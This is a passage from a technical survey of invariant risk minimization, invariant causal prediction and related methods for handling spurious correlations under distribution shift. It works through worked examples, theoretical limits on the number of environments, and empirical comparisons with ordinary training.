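Even here, it matters whether $X_2$ adds any information about $Y$. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls invariant features fully informative if $Y \perp X \mid X_1$ in every environment, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known, and partially informative otherwise. In the graph just described, $X_1$ is fully informative if $Y$ has no effect on $X_2$ or $Z$.

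Ahuja and colleagues argue that most human-labelled data are of the fully informative kind. Someone labelling a clear photograph of a cow looks at the cow, and would use the background only if the animal were blurred. Two versions of Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour predicts the label in training but not in testing, show the difference. In the original version, random errors were added to the labels before the digits were coloured, so the colour contains information about the final label that the shape lacks. IRM improved on ERM by about 50% on this version, but did no better than ERM on a version with clean labels.

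For example, let $X_1$ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, let $Y$ equal $X_1$, and let $X_2$ agree with $X_1$ with a probability above 1/2 that depends on the environment. A linear classifier with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $(w_1 + w_2)/2$ makes no errors in any training environment as long as $w_1 > |w_2|$. All these classifiers are optimal in every environment, so IRM's criterion does not favor the one with $w_2 = 0$, even if more environments are added. Their predictions differ only when $X_2$ takes a value other than 0 or 1. With $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.75, so the input $X_1 = 1$, $X_2 = -1$ scores 0.5 and is labeled 0 instead of 1.

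Linear regression avoids this problem because squared loss has only one best set of weights, which puts no weight on $X_2$. For linear classification, Ahuja and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee good performance in new environments if the invariant features can take values that never occurred in training. When those features can take only values that occurred in training, their paper proposes combining invariance with an information bottleneck, which favors representations that carry less information about the input.

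### Labels that cause the features

The graph for the retina photographs is anti-causal because the disease damages the blood vessels, so the arrow is $Y \to X_1$. $U$ affects both $Y$ and $Z$, and $Y$ may also affect $X_2$. Conditioning on $Y$ blocks the path $E \to U \to Y \to X_1$, so the stable distribution is $P(X_1 \mid Y)$. This means that patients with the disease are equally likely to show damaged vessels at every clinic.

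A predictor needs $P(Y \mid X_1)$, however, and this also depends on the base rate $\pi_e = P_e(Y = 1)$, the share of patients who have the disease. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P_e(Y=1 \mid x_1)}{P_e(Y=0 \mid x_1)} = \frac{P(x_1 \mid Y=1)}{P(x_1 \mid Y=0)} \cdot \frac{\pi_e}{1-\pi_e}.$$

Suppose $X_1$ is a yes-or-no sign that matches the label 75% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease. A patient with the sign then has the disease with probability 25% if the base rate is 10%, 75% if it is 50%, and 96% if it is 90%, so no fixed rule is best at all three base rates.

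Since only the base rate changes, one can correct for it by weighting each training example by $P_0(Y)/P_e(Y)$, where $P_0$ is a fixed reference distribution of labels. The best predictor from $X_1$ is then the same in every environment. At a new clinic with a known base rate, one can adjust the odds with the formula above. One can also estimate the base rate without labels. The sign appears in a fraction $0.25 + 0.5\pi$ of patients, so if 30% have it, the base rate $\pi$ is 10%. If the base rate hardly changes, as Wang and Veitch think is common, ignoring the shift does little harm.

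Wang and Veitch also tested a method that does not match the graph. In their four training environments, $X_1$ matched a two-valued label 75% of the time and $X_2$ matched it 80% to 95% of the time, while the base rate ranged from 10% to 90%. In the test environment, the base rate was 50% and $X_2$ matched the label only 10% of the time. IRM still used $X_2$, and its scores imply 42.5% accuracy there. With the weighting, IRM did not use $X_2$ and reached 75%, the best possible with $X_1$ alone.

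Wang and Veitch then reversed the arrow, so that $X_1$ caused $Y$ and the frequency of $X_1$ varied between environments. Now plain IRM found the right predictor, and weighted IRM gave every input a score of zero because the weighting had destroyed the stable relation. Before weighting, $X_1$ matched $Y$ 75% of the time in every environment. After both labels were weighted equally, it matched 61% of the time in two environments and 72% in the other two. Wang and Veitch note that users of IRM routinely balance labels this way, often without reporting it. These users are in effect assuming an anti-causal graph.

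### A hidden cause shared by the label and the spurious features

In the confounded-outcome graph, $X_1$ again causes $Y$, but now $U$ also causes $Y$ and affects $X_2$ through $Z$. Wang and Veitch give the example of predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Upbeat people write differently and are more likely to call a review helpful, and they may be more common among book buyers than among electronics buyers.

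Every path from $E$ to $X_1$ contains a collider, so $P(X_1)$ is stable. This stability helps little with prediction, because $P(X_1)$ does not involve the label, and pure noise would also have a stable distribution. $P(Y \mid X_1)$ changes with the distribution of $U$, so in general no fixed predictor is best in every environment.

The form of the label's equation can limit how much the relationship between $X_1$ and $Y$ changes across environments. If $Y = X_1 + U + N_Y$ with $U$ independent of $X_1$, the mean of $Y$ given $X_1$ is $X_1 + \mathbb{E}_e[U]$. The slope is the same in every environment and only the intercept changes. If $U$ multiplies $X_1$ instead, even the sign of the slope can change.

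### Learning the graph from data

If the environments really change $U$ and no dependences cancel, each graph makes exactly one of three independences hold for $X_1$:

| Graph | $Y \perp E \mid X_1$ | $X_1 \perp E \mid Y$ | $X_1 \perp E$ | Same best predictor from $X_1$ everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded-descendant | holds | fails | fails | yes |
| Anti-causal | fails | holds | fails | after correcting for the base rate |
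| Confounded-outcome | fails | fails | holds | not in general |

In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) use this pattern to choose the graph automatically. They train a representation to minimize the prediction loss in the worst environments plus a penalty based mainly on whichever independence it comes closest to satisfying. After training, the independence with the smallest violation determines the graph. The prediction loss is needed because a constant representation satisfies all three independences.

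On synthetic data from three environments, the method chose the correct graph in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 samples and at least 95% with 5,000. On five benchmarks built from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs. Its choice was unstable with only two environments.

The choice of graph is meaningful only if the data come from one of these three graphs and $P(X)$, $P(X \mid Y)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$ all vary between environments. Wang and Veitch point out that if the base rate is constant in their two-valued example, both directions of the arrow between $X_1$ and $Y$ explain the data equally well. The frequency of $X_1$ is then also constant, so $X_1$ satisfies all three independences. The Colored MNIST experiment of Behnam and Wang also appears to have a constant base rate, because its two training environments differ only in how well the colour matches the label. Their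 method chose the anti-causal graph in 92% of runs, but the relation between shape and label cannot have determined this choice. When the colours were reversed, the method's accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ERM, 21.3% for IRM and about 50% for random guessing.

The proof that the method finds the right graph also assumes that $X_1$ predicts almost as well as the best predictor in the training environments. In the two-valued example, $X_1$ is right 75% of the time, while $X_2$ is right at least 80% of the time in every training environment. When spurious features predict this well, satisfying the correct independence also lowers training accuracy, and satisfying a wrong one may lower it less.

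The conditional tests also have a problem when base rates differ across environments. To test $X_1 \perp E \mid Y$, the method subtracts from each variable its predicted value given $Y$ and checks whether the residuals are dependent. The theory requires these residuals to be independent of $Y$. The environment label is categorical and its probabilities change with $Y$ when base rates differ, so its residual cannot be independent of $Y$.

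Behnam and Wang found that none of the three independences held exactly on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Their method selected the confounded-descendant graph when they held out the photographs or the cartoons, and the anti-causal graph when they held out the paintings or the sketches. The causal relation between a picture and its category can hardly depend on which style they held out, so it seems safer to regard the selected graph as a setting that suited the training data. Average accuracy rose from 62.2% with ERM to 64.3% with their method, but they chose the strength of the penalty using the test environment, which would not be possible in practice.

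### Missing direct causes

The hidden $U$ in the confounded-outcome graph is a direct cause of the label that nobody measured. In such cases, dropping the spurious features can make predictions worse even in new environments, as Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, show. Let $X_C$ be the observed direct causes and $H$ the unobserved ones. Then

$$P_e(Y \mid X_C) = \int P(Y \mid X_C, h)\, P_e(h \mid X_C)\, dh.$$

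The first factor in the integral is stable if modularity holds, but the second can change, and then $P_e(Y \mid X_C)$ generally changes too. A feature that does not cause the label may be a proxy for $H$.

Their main example has one observed cause $X_1$, one hidden cause $H$ and a proxy $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + H + N_Y, \qquad X_2 = H - X_1 + N_2,$$

where $X_1$, $H$ and the noise terms are independent standard normal variables. The best prediction is $X_1$ from the observed cause alone, and $(3X_1 + X_2)/2$ from both features. If one keeps these two rules fixed and changes the environment, their mean squared errors are:

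| Change in the environment | $X_1$ only | $X_1$ and $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1.5 |
| mean of $H$ rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| noise of variance 10 added to $H$ | 12 | 4 |
| noise of variance 10 added to $X_2$ | 2 | 4 |

The observed cause is the safer choice only when the environment disturbs the proxy. When the environment changes the hidden cause, the proxy reflects part of that change.

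Zuo and Wang therefore let the choice of features depend on the environment. For each set of features, they fit a predictor on the pooled data and measure its error in each training environment. They use these errors to learn a rule that selects a feature set based on summaries of the inputs, such as their standard deviations and correlations. In a new environment, the rule needs a batch of inputs but no labels.

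The simulated environments shifted the mean of $H$ or added noise to $X_1$ or $X_2$. The average error was 3.38 with $X_1$ only, 2.29 with both features and 2.11 with the adaptive rule. A more flexible method, which lets every coefficient vary with the summaries, had the lowest error, 1.81. It did worse than the adaptive rule when there were five or more irrelevant features, or when shifts were much weaker in training than in testing. With few training environments and very noisy labels, the adaptive rule did worse than always keeping the proxy (2.80 compared with 2.49).

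Zuo and Wang also predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington from four weather variables, treating each of 730 days as an environment. The error was 35.08 for ordinary least squares, 33.78 for the adaptive rule and 30.37 for the flexible method. Invariant causal prediction had an error of 47.44, but this does not measure how well the causal variables predict, because no set of variables passed its test and it predicted the average instead. In a second application, predicting log income across American states, the error was 0.6140 for the adaptive rule and 0.6165 for least squares, a difference much smaller than the variation between groups of states.

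The last two rows of the table show the limit of this approach. Both changes raise the variance of $X_2$ from 3 to 13 and leave the distribution of the inputs otherwise the same. Yet the predictor should keep $X_2$ after the first change and drop it after the second, so no rule based on unlabelled inputs can get both right. Choosing correctly requires knowing which kind of change is plausible or collecting some labels.

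### A hidden variable that switches the label's mechanism

Part of the logic of invariant causal prediction still applies when a hidden cause $H$ takes only a few values. Christiansen and Peters (2018), in *Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference in the Presence of Discrete Latent Variables*, start from the observation that $Y$ still has a stable distribution given its observed causes and $H$. A test that accepts a set of features $S$ whenever some hidden variable $H$ makes $P(Y \mid X_S, H)$ stable needs further restrictions. Without them, every set passes, because one can invent an $H$ that takes a different value for each observation, so the intersection of the accepted sets is always empty.

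They therefore assume that $H$ has a small, fixed number of values, usually two, and that $Y$ follows a linear regression with normal noise for each value:

$$Y = \mu_j + X_S\beta_j + \varepsilon_j \quad \text{when } H = j, \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim N(0, \sigma_j^2).$$

This is a switching regression. A set $S$ is h-invariant ("hidden invariant") if the same parameters $\mu_j$, $\beta_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ fit every environment. The share of observations with each value of $H$ may vary between environments.

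For example, suppose the slope of $Y$ on its only observed cause is 1 when $H = 1$ and 2 when $H = 2$, and $H$ is independent of that cause. In an environment where the two values are equally common, an ordinary regression finds a slope of 1.5. In one where 90% of the observations have $H = 2$, it finds 1.9. Invariant causal prediction would reject the true cause, although the line for each value of $H$ is the same in both environments. No fixed predictor of $Y$ is best in both, and since the inputs are independent of $H$, one cannot tell from unlabelled inputs which mixture applies. One can still test whether the two lines are stable across environments.

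Christiansen and Peters test a set of predictors by fitting a switching regression separately in each environment and computing a confidence region for its parameters, allowing for the arbitrary numbering of the hidden values. They reject the set if the regions have no point in common. The remaining steps are the same as in invariant causal prediction, and the same coverage guarantee holds with enough data if the observed direct causes are h-invariant. Environments may intervene on $H$, and so affect the label indirectly, but they may not change the label's equation.

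In some simulations with 100 to 500 observations, the test rejected the true set about half the time. The method still kept false inclusions within the intended 5%, probably because rejecting the true set often leaves nothing to return. When the hidden variable was continuous, the method mostly returned the empty set.

Christiansen and Peters also applied the method to satellite data on the faint light that plants emit during photosynthesis. Background knowledge suggests that only one of the three candidate variables, the sunlight that chlorophyll absorbs, is a direct cause. The strength of its effect depends on the type of vegetation. They used only cropland and evergreen needleleaf forest, removed the vegetation labels, and treated two halves of the year as environments. With up to 390 observations, the method mostly returned the correct cause. At some larger sample sizes it also returned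 incoming sunlight, possibly because the measure of absorbed light is itself an estimate. Above 1,459 observations, it rejected every set of candidate variables, since even small differences between the halves of the year were detectable.

In this example, vegetation type is a hidden environment within the two labelled ones. Christiansen and Peters recovered it for more than 95% of the map cells by using the correct cause and the fact that vegetation type did not change during the year.

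## Invariant risk minimization and the diversity it needs

Invariant causal prediction chooses among variables that are already defined, such as test scores or gene activities. Images and text do not come with such variables. In Colored MNIST, where each digit is red or green, every pixel inside a digit depends on both the shape and the colour, so no subset of the pixel values contains the shape alone. Adding the red and green values of each pixel would give the shape without the colour, but that sum is a new variable that someone has to construct. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that causal relations presumably hold between the things a camera records, not between pixels. A method for images or text therefore has to learn a representation $\Phi$, a function that computes features from the raw input, while looking for invariance.

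### The objective and the gradient penalty

Invariant risk minimization chooses $\Phi$ together with a classifier $w$ by solving

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

The sum rewards accurate predictions. The constraint excludes representations whose best classifier differs between environments. The constraint alone is not enough, because a representation that ignores the input satisfies it whenever the base rate is the same in every environment.

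With squared loss, the best classifier predicts the mean of $Y$ given the representation, so the constraint requires $\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi(X) = h]$ to be the same in all environments where $h$ occurs. This is weaker than the independence $Y \perp E \mid \Phi(X)$. For example, if only the variance of the noise in $Y$ changes between environments, IRM still accepts the direct causes, whereas invariant causal prediction rejects them. For a 0/1 label the two requirements are equivalent, because the mean is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution.

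The constraint is hard to enforce, since checking it means solving a separate optimization problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation, IRMv1, which nearly all later work uses:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

Here $\Phi$ outputs the prediction itself, and the classifier is the number 1, which multiplies that output. The loss term is the same as in ERM. The penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in environment $e$, in which case 1 is not the best classifier there. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy.

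Fixing $w$ at 1 does not, in principle, limit the possible predictors, because doubling $\Phi$ and halving $w$ gives the same predictor. It also prevents an optimizer from shrinking the penalty by rescaling $\Phi$ and $w$ without changing any prediction. The distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment would work poorly as a penalty, though it is a more obvious choice. If the representation contains a spurious feature multiplied by a tiny number, the best classifier gives that feature a huge weight. The distance therefore grows as the representation approaches the correct one and falls to zero only when the feature disappears completely.

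Colored MNIST was the main demonstration. The shape of the digit matches the label 75% of the time. The colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test environment. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test environment, where a network trained on grey images reached 73.0%. Behnam and Wang obtained far lower accuracy for IRM on their version of this task, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on details of the set-up or the tuning.

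### A spurious predictor with zero penalty

With squared loss, the IRMv1 penalty for the whole predictor $f$ is zero in environment $e$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)^2] = \mathbb{E}_e[f(X)Y]$. This is one equation per environment, whereas a stable conditional mean needs one for every value that $f$ can take. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) use two inputs and a label, each 1 or −1, to show that a predictor can have zero penalty without a stable conditional mean.

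Suppose $X_1$ matches $Y$ 90% of the time in every environment, while $X_2$ matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other. The two inputs make their mistakes independently. Let $c_e$ be the mean of $X_2Y$, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.4 in the other. For a predictor $f = aX_1 + bX_2$, the penalty is zero if

$$a^2 + b^2 - 0.8a + b\,c_e\,(1.6a - 1) = 0.$$

One solution is $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$, the invariant predictor. Another has $a = 0.625$, which makes the last term zero whatever $c_e$ is, and $b \approx 0.33$, which then makes the remaining terms cancel. This second predictor relies on $X_2$, yet its penalty is zero in every possible environment of this kind, so adding training environments would not rule it out.

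IRMv1 also ranks this predictor above the invariant one. If the loss is half the mean squared error, this predictor has an average training loss of 0.167, compared with 0.180 for the invariant predictor. In a new environment where $X_2$ matches $Y$ only 10% of the time, its loss rises to 0.38, while the invariant predictor's stays at 0.18. Even ERM does better than this predictor there, with a loss of 0.28.

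The original IRM constraint would rule out the false solution, because when $X_1 = 1$ and $X_2 = -1$, the predictor outputs 0.29 in both training environments, but the mean of $Y$ is 0.38 in one and 0.59 in the other. The penalty does not detect this difference because errors on other inputs cancel it in the average. In this example, the false solution exists only if $X_1$ matches $Y$ at least about 85% of the time, so the failure affects tasks with a fairly reliable invariant feature.

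One remedy is to require equal risk in all environments as well, which is the idea behind V-REx. When the penalty is zero, the risk here is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8a - b\,c_e)$, which is the same in both environments only if $b = 0$. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) analyses this combination for the two-bit example. But if the noise in $Y$ has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in another, the correct predictor has unequal risks, and a method that requires equal risks will reject it.

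Kamath and colleagues also found that IRM is sensitive to sampling variation. Even if $X_1$ matches $Y$ equally often in two environments, the frequencies in two finite samples will differ a little, so enforcing the constraint exactly would exclude $X_1$ too. The constraint therefore has to allow small violations, but this also admits spurious features whose relation to the label changes only slightly.

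### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments the original IRM objective needs, assuming unlimited data from each. In their model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with the same probabilities in every environment. The invariant features are normal with mean $y\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the spurious features $z_s$ are normal with mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ depend on the environment. The input mixes all the features, but each could in principle be recovered from it.

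If the mixture and the representation are both linear, IRM needs more environments than there are spurious dimensions. To see why, suppose the representation includes a weighted sum $p \cdot z_s$ of the spurious features, where $p$ has length 1. The best weight on this sum in environment $e$ is $2\,p\cdot\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$. The sum therefore looks invariant if

$$p \cdot \mu_e = \sigma_e^2\, t \quad \text{for every training environment } e,$$

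with the same number $t$ each time. With $m$ environments and $d_s$ spurious dimensions, these are $m$ equations in $d_s + 1$ unknowns, the entries of $p$ and the number $t$. When $m \le d_s$, there are more unknowns than equations, so a spurious combination can always pass. When $m > d_s$, the only solution is generally zero, and every useful representation that satisfies the constraint ignores the spurious features.

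For example, two spurious features might have variance 1 and means $(3y, y)$ in one training environment and $(y, 3y)$ in the other. Each feature's mean changes between environments, but their sum has mean $4y$ in both. If there is also one invariant feature with mean $y$ and variance 1, and both labels are equally common, the invariant feature alone gives 84% accuracy and the sum alone gives 99.8%. IRM's best solution uses both. In a new environment with spurious means $(-3y, -y)$, that solution is right about 1% of the time. A third training environment with means $(y, y)$ would have exposed the problem, because the sum's mean there is $2y$.

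Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that when $m \le d_s$ and the vectors $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor. Even a perfect optimizer would therefore choose spurious features. In many cases, as in the example, a predictor that uses only spurious features also beats the invariant one.

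Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier proved a guarantee for linear regression that requires about $d - r + d/r$ suitably different environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so a representation of rank 100 would need roughly 150,000 environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues' threshold depends instead on the number of spurious dimensions. That number may be far smaller, but the threshold is still likely to exceed the handful of hospitals or cameras in a typical data set.

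Counting equations no longer helps when the representation is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues place balls around the training environments in the space of spurious features. They then construct a representation that outputs only the invariant features for examples inside the balls and all the features for examples outside. Nearly all the training data fall inside, so the predictor looks invariant and its penalty is tiny. With 1,000 spurious dimensions and balls of a moderate size, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside. In a new environment whose spurious means are far enough from those in training, nearly every example falls outside, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97% of the time.

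This result shows that the objective permits such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training a neural network would find it. A flexible network can also satisfy the constraint in a less contrived way. If the input reveals the environment, $Y \perp E \mid X$ holds automatically, because the environment adds no information to the input. A representation that keeps the whole input, including its spurious features, is then invariant. The chest X-rays come close to this case, since a network could almost always identify which hospital system an image came from.

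### Measuring diversity

A simple count treats two nearly identical hospitals like two very different ones. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much environments differ. They divide the input into a part $X_{\text{inv}}$ with $k$ invariant dimensions and a part $X_{\text{sp}}$ with the other $d - k$. For each spurious coordinate $j$, let $\Delta_j(x)$ be the largest difference between any two environments in the mean of that coordinate given $X_{\text{inv}} = x$. The separation is

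$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{inv}})^2\right]}.$$

This number depends only on the coordinates that change most, so it can be large even if some combination of features never changes. To detect such combinations, Zhou and colleagues consider a linear model in which $X_{\text{sp}} = \mu_e Y$ plus noise, and define the environment-difference matrix

$$F = \sum_{e < e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^\top.$$

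Its smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}(F)$, measures how much the environments vary along the direction in which they vary least. In the example above, $\mu_e$ is $(3, 1)$ in one environment and $(1, 3)$ in the other. If the part of $Y$ that $X_{\text{inv}}$ predicts has variance 1, as the model assumes, then $\gamma = 2$ and the eigenvalues of $F$ are 8 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the sum of the two features, which IRM wrongly treats as invariant. A third environment with $\mu_e = (1, 1)$ raises the smallest eigenvalue to 4. With $m$ environments, $F$ has rank at most $m - 1$, so $\lambda_{\min}(F)$ can be positive only if $m$ exceeds the number of spurious dimensions, the same threshold that Rosenfeld and colleagues found.

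When $\lambda_{\min}(F)$ is at least a constant times $\gamma^2$, the number of examples required from each environment is proportional to

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{m\,\gamma^2}.$$

With fewer than $n^*/2$ examples, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than $2n^*$, some method has an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, though it may need an impractical amount of computation. Halving $\gamma$ quadruples the data requirement, and if $\mu_e$ is the same in every environment, no amount of data is enough. The theorem also assumes that departures from the correct subspace measurably reduce invariance, which Zhou and colleagues do not derive in general.

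In the synthetic tests, the task was usually to pick out four invariant coordinates among 20. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correct choices from 0.20, about what random guessing would give, to 1.00. Raising the number of examples from 200 to 2,000 increased it from 0.70 to 1.00. These tests used four environments for 16 spurious dimensions, too few for the theorem to apply. They suggest that far fewer environments can suffice when the invariant features are individual coordinates rather than arbitrary combinations of them.

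The tests on image data are harder to interpret. The table gives accuracy on the worst-classified group:

| Data set | ERM, low diversity | IRM, low diversity | ERM, high diversity | IRM, high diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

For the photographs and the birds, "low diversity" meant that the environments shared a strong spurious correlation, and "high diversity" meant that this correlation was absent. Any method should improve when the correlation disappears, and ERM improved more than IRM. On Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues varied $\gamma$ itself from 0 to 0.8, but IRM's lead over ERM grew only from 7 to 8 points. The lead at $\gamma = 0$ cannot come from comparing environments, because colour has the same relation to the label in all of them.

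### A conditional computational barrier

Even when the data determine the invariant features, finding them may take too long. Zhou and colleagues prove this under an assumption they call the samplable supervised sparse recovery primitive. They assume there is a family of prediction problems in which $Y$ depends on many inputs $Z$ only through one hidden direction $v$ with few nonzero entries. They also assume that a computer can generate examples quickly without knowing $v$, and that an exhaustive search can find $v$ from a moderate number of examples but no polynomial-time algorithm can.

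The proof adds a single spurious input $W$, equal to $\mu_e Y$ plus noise, with a different $\mu_e$ in each environment. The invariant predictive direction is then $v$. An efficient algorithm that recovered it would also solve the original sparse problem, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough for this argument.

The assumption is motivated by the planted clique problem, the task of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. Researchers widely believe that this is hard when the group is small. But Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from the hardness of planted clique, so the barrier might not hold even if planted clique is hard.

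The construction is also weaker evidence about spurious correlations than the result might suggest, because the difficulty lies in finding the predictive direction within $Z$ and would remain if one deleted $W$ and used a single environment. $W$ is easy to detect because its covariance with $Y$ changes between environments. Zhou and colleagues describe several cases where efficient methods work, such as when simple correlations with the label vary for the spurious features and stay constant for the invariant ones. In their synthetic tests, the best efficient method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search, although those tests did not implement the hard construction from the proof.

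### Recovering the latent causes

IRM is designed to find a stable predictor, not to reconstruct the variables that generated the input. Invariance alone is not enough to reconstruct them. For example, if $Y = Z_1 + Z_2$ plus noise, then $(Z_1, Z_2)$, $(Z_1 + Z_2, Z_1 - Z_2)$ and the sum $Z_1 + Z_2$ alone all give the same stable prediction of $Y$, so the invariance of the label's mean cannot single out the original pair.

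Methods such as iCaRL and LaCIM add assumptions about how the latent variables are distributed. iCaRL assumes that, given the label and the environment, the latent variables follow a distribution from a particular family, whose parameters change with both. If the parameters change in enough different ways, one can recover the latent variables up to their order and simple transformations. Tests of conditional independence then identify the direct causes of the label. LaCIM aims to separate the latent variables that cause the label from others correlated with those causes, rather than recover the full graph.

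These assumptions exclude the representation with balls around the training environments, because a model of the latent variables has to account for how those variables produce the whole input. Diversity is still needed, and identification requires more distinct combinations of label and environment as the number of latent variables grows. The guarantee no longer holds if the assumed family is wrong.

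### Does IRM beat ordinary training?

Early enthusiasm for IRM faded in 2020, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark that compared many methods under the same tuning procedure. As Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, summarize the evidence, IRM and its variants often failed to beat well-tuned ERM. Their own tests, all with correct environment labels, show where the difference lies. The figures are accuracies in percent in the test environments:

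| Data set | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with modified penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 28.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| PACS | 76.7 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| VLCS | 57.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 |

The two coloured data sets each have one spurious feature, whose relation to the label differs between environments. In PACS, the environments are four styles of picture, and in VLCS they are collections of photographs from different sources. Both data sets have only a few environments, which differ in many ways at once. IRM's advantage disappears on PACS and VLCS, as one would expect when there are few environments relative to the number of spurious dimensions, although these experiments do not isolate that cause.

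Large networks create a further problem because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. Yoshida and Slavakis proved that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the derivative can change with $w$. A network with almost no training loss therefore has almost no penalty, whichever features it uses. Sagawa and colleagues had the same problem when they minimized the worst group's loss.

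IRMv1 estimates the causal weights less accurately when the environments are similar. In a linear simulation by Yoshida and Slavakis, the noise level was 0.2 in one environment and 2 in the other. Lowering the second level to 0.6 raised IRMv1's error in the causal weights from 0.49 to 1.42. A version of the penalty that emphasizes the environment with the largest violation reduced these errors to 0.22 and 1.01, but did not make up for the missing diversity.

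The choice of $\lambda$ is also delicate, as Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, showed in August 2026. For a single feature $X$ with weight $\beta$ and squared loss, the penalty in environment $e$ is

$$\beta^2 (c_e - q_e \beta)^2, \qquad c_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XY], \quad q_e = \mathbb{E}_e[X^2].$$

The penalty is zero at $\beta = 0$ and also at $\beta = c_e/q_e$, the best weight for that environment. If the best weights in different environments are close together, a stronger penalty can keep a spurious feature's weight near them instead of pushing it to zero. This is probably part of the reason that IRM's reliance on a spurious feature does not fall steadily as $\lambda$ increases, which Wang and colleagues predicted and observed. They also found that increasing the penalty harmed the stable features earlier with 256 examples per environment than with 8,192.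 All their experiments used constructed data, and most used small networks.

The most favourable recent results come from text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (November 2026) trained linear classifiers on the output of a fixed language model, using book reviews, news articles and film descriptions. They created a spurious cue in three ways: the label determined the cue, a hidden variable influenced both, or the selection of examples made them correlated. Each task had two training environments, in which the cue predicted the label with different strength, and a test environment in which the relation was reversed. IRMv1 beat ERM in the test environment by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points across all nine combinations of text type and cue. On new data from the training environments, it scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM because it had discarded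 a cue that still worked there.

Each of these tasks has one main spurious cue and two environments, which is just enough by the linear count. The fixed language model also keeps the classifier from fitting the training data perfectly. IRM gained nothing when the cue had the same strength in both training environments. It began to help when the strengths differed slightly, and generally did better as the difference grew.

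Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They resampled the data so that the gender typical of the profession appeared 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, and reversed the relation for testing. Across ten pairs of professions, accuracy averaged 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRMv1. The advantage was larger for professions with similar descriptions, such as physician and nurse, where gender is more useful to ERM for telling the professions apart during training.

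The gains were much smaller when the cue had a meaning of its own. The name Morgan Freeman was correlated with positive film reviews and Adam Sandler with negative ones. With $\lambda = 10$, overall test accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 73.9% for ERM. With $\lambda = 100$, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on the original reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%.

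In all these text experiments, the researchers knew the spurious cue and built the environments to expose it. Environments that already exist have been less useful. Grunenwald and colleagues cite earlier work on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In that work, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, such as fiction or telephone conversations, and did better when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

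## What a do-intervention removes when the environment is observed

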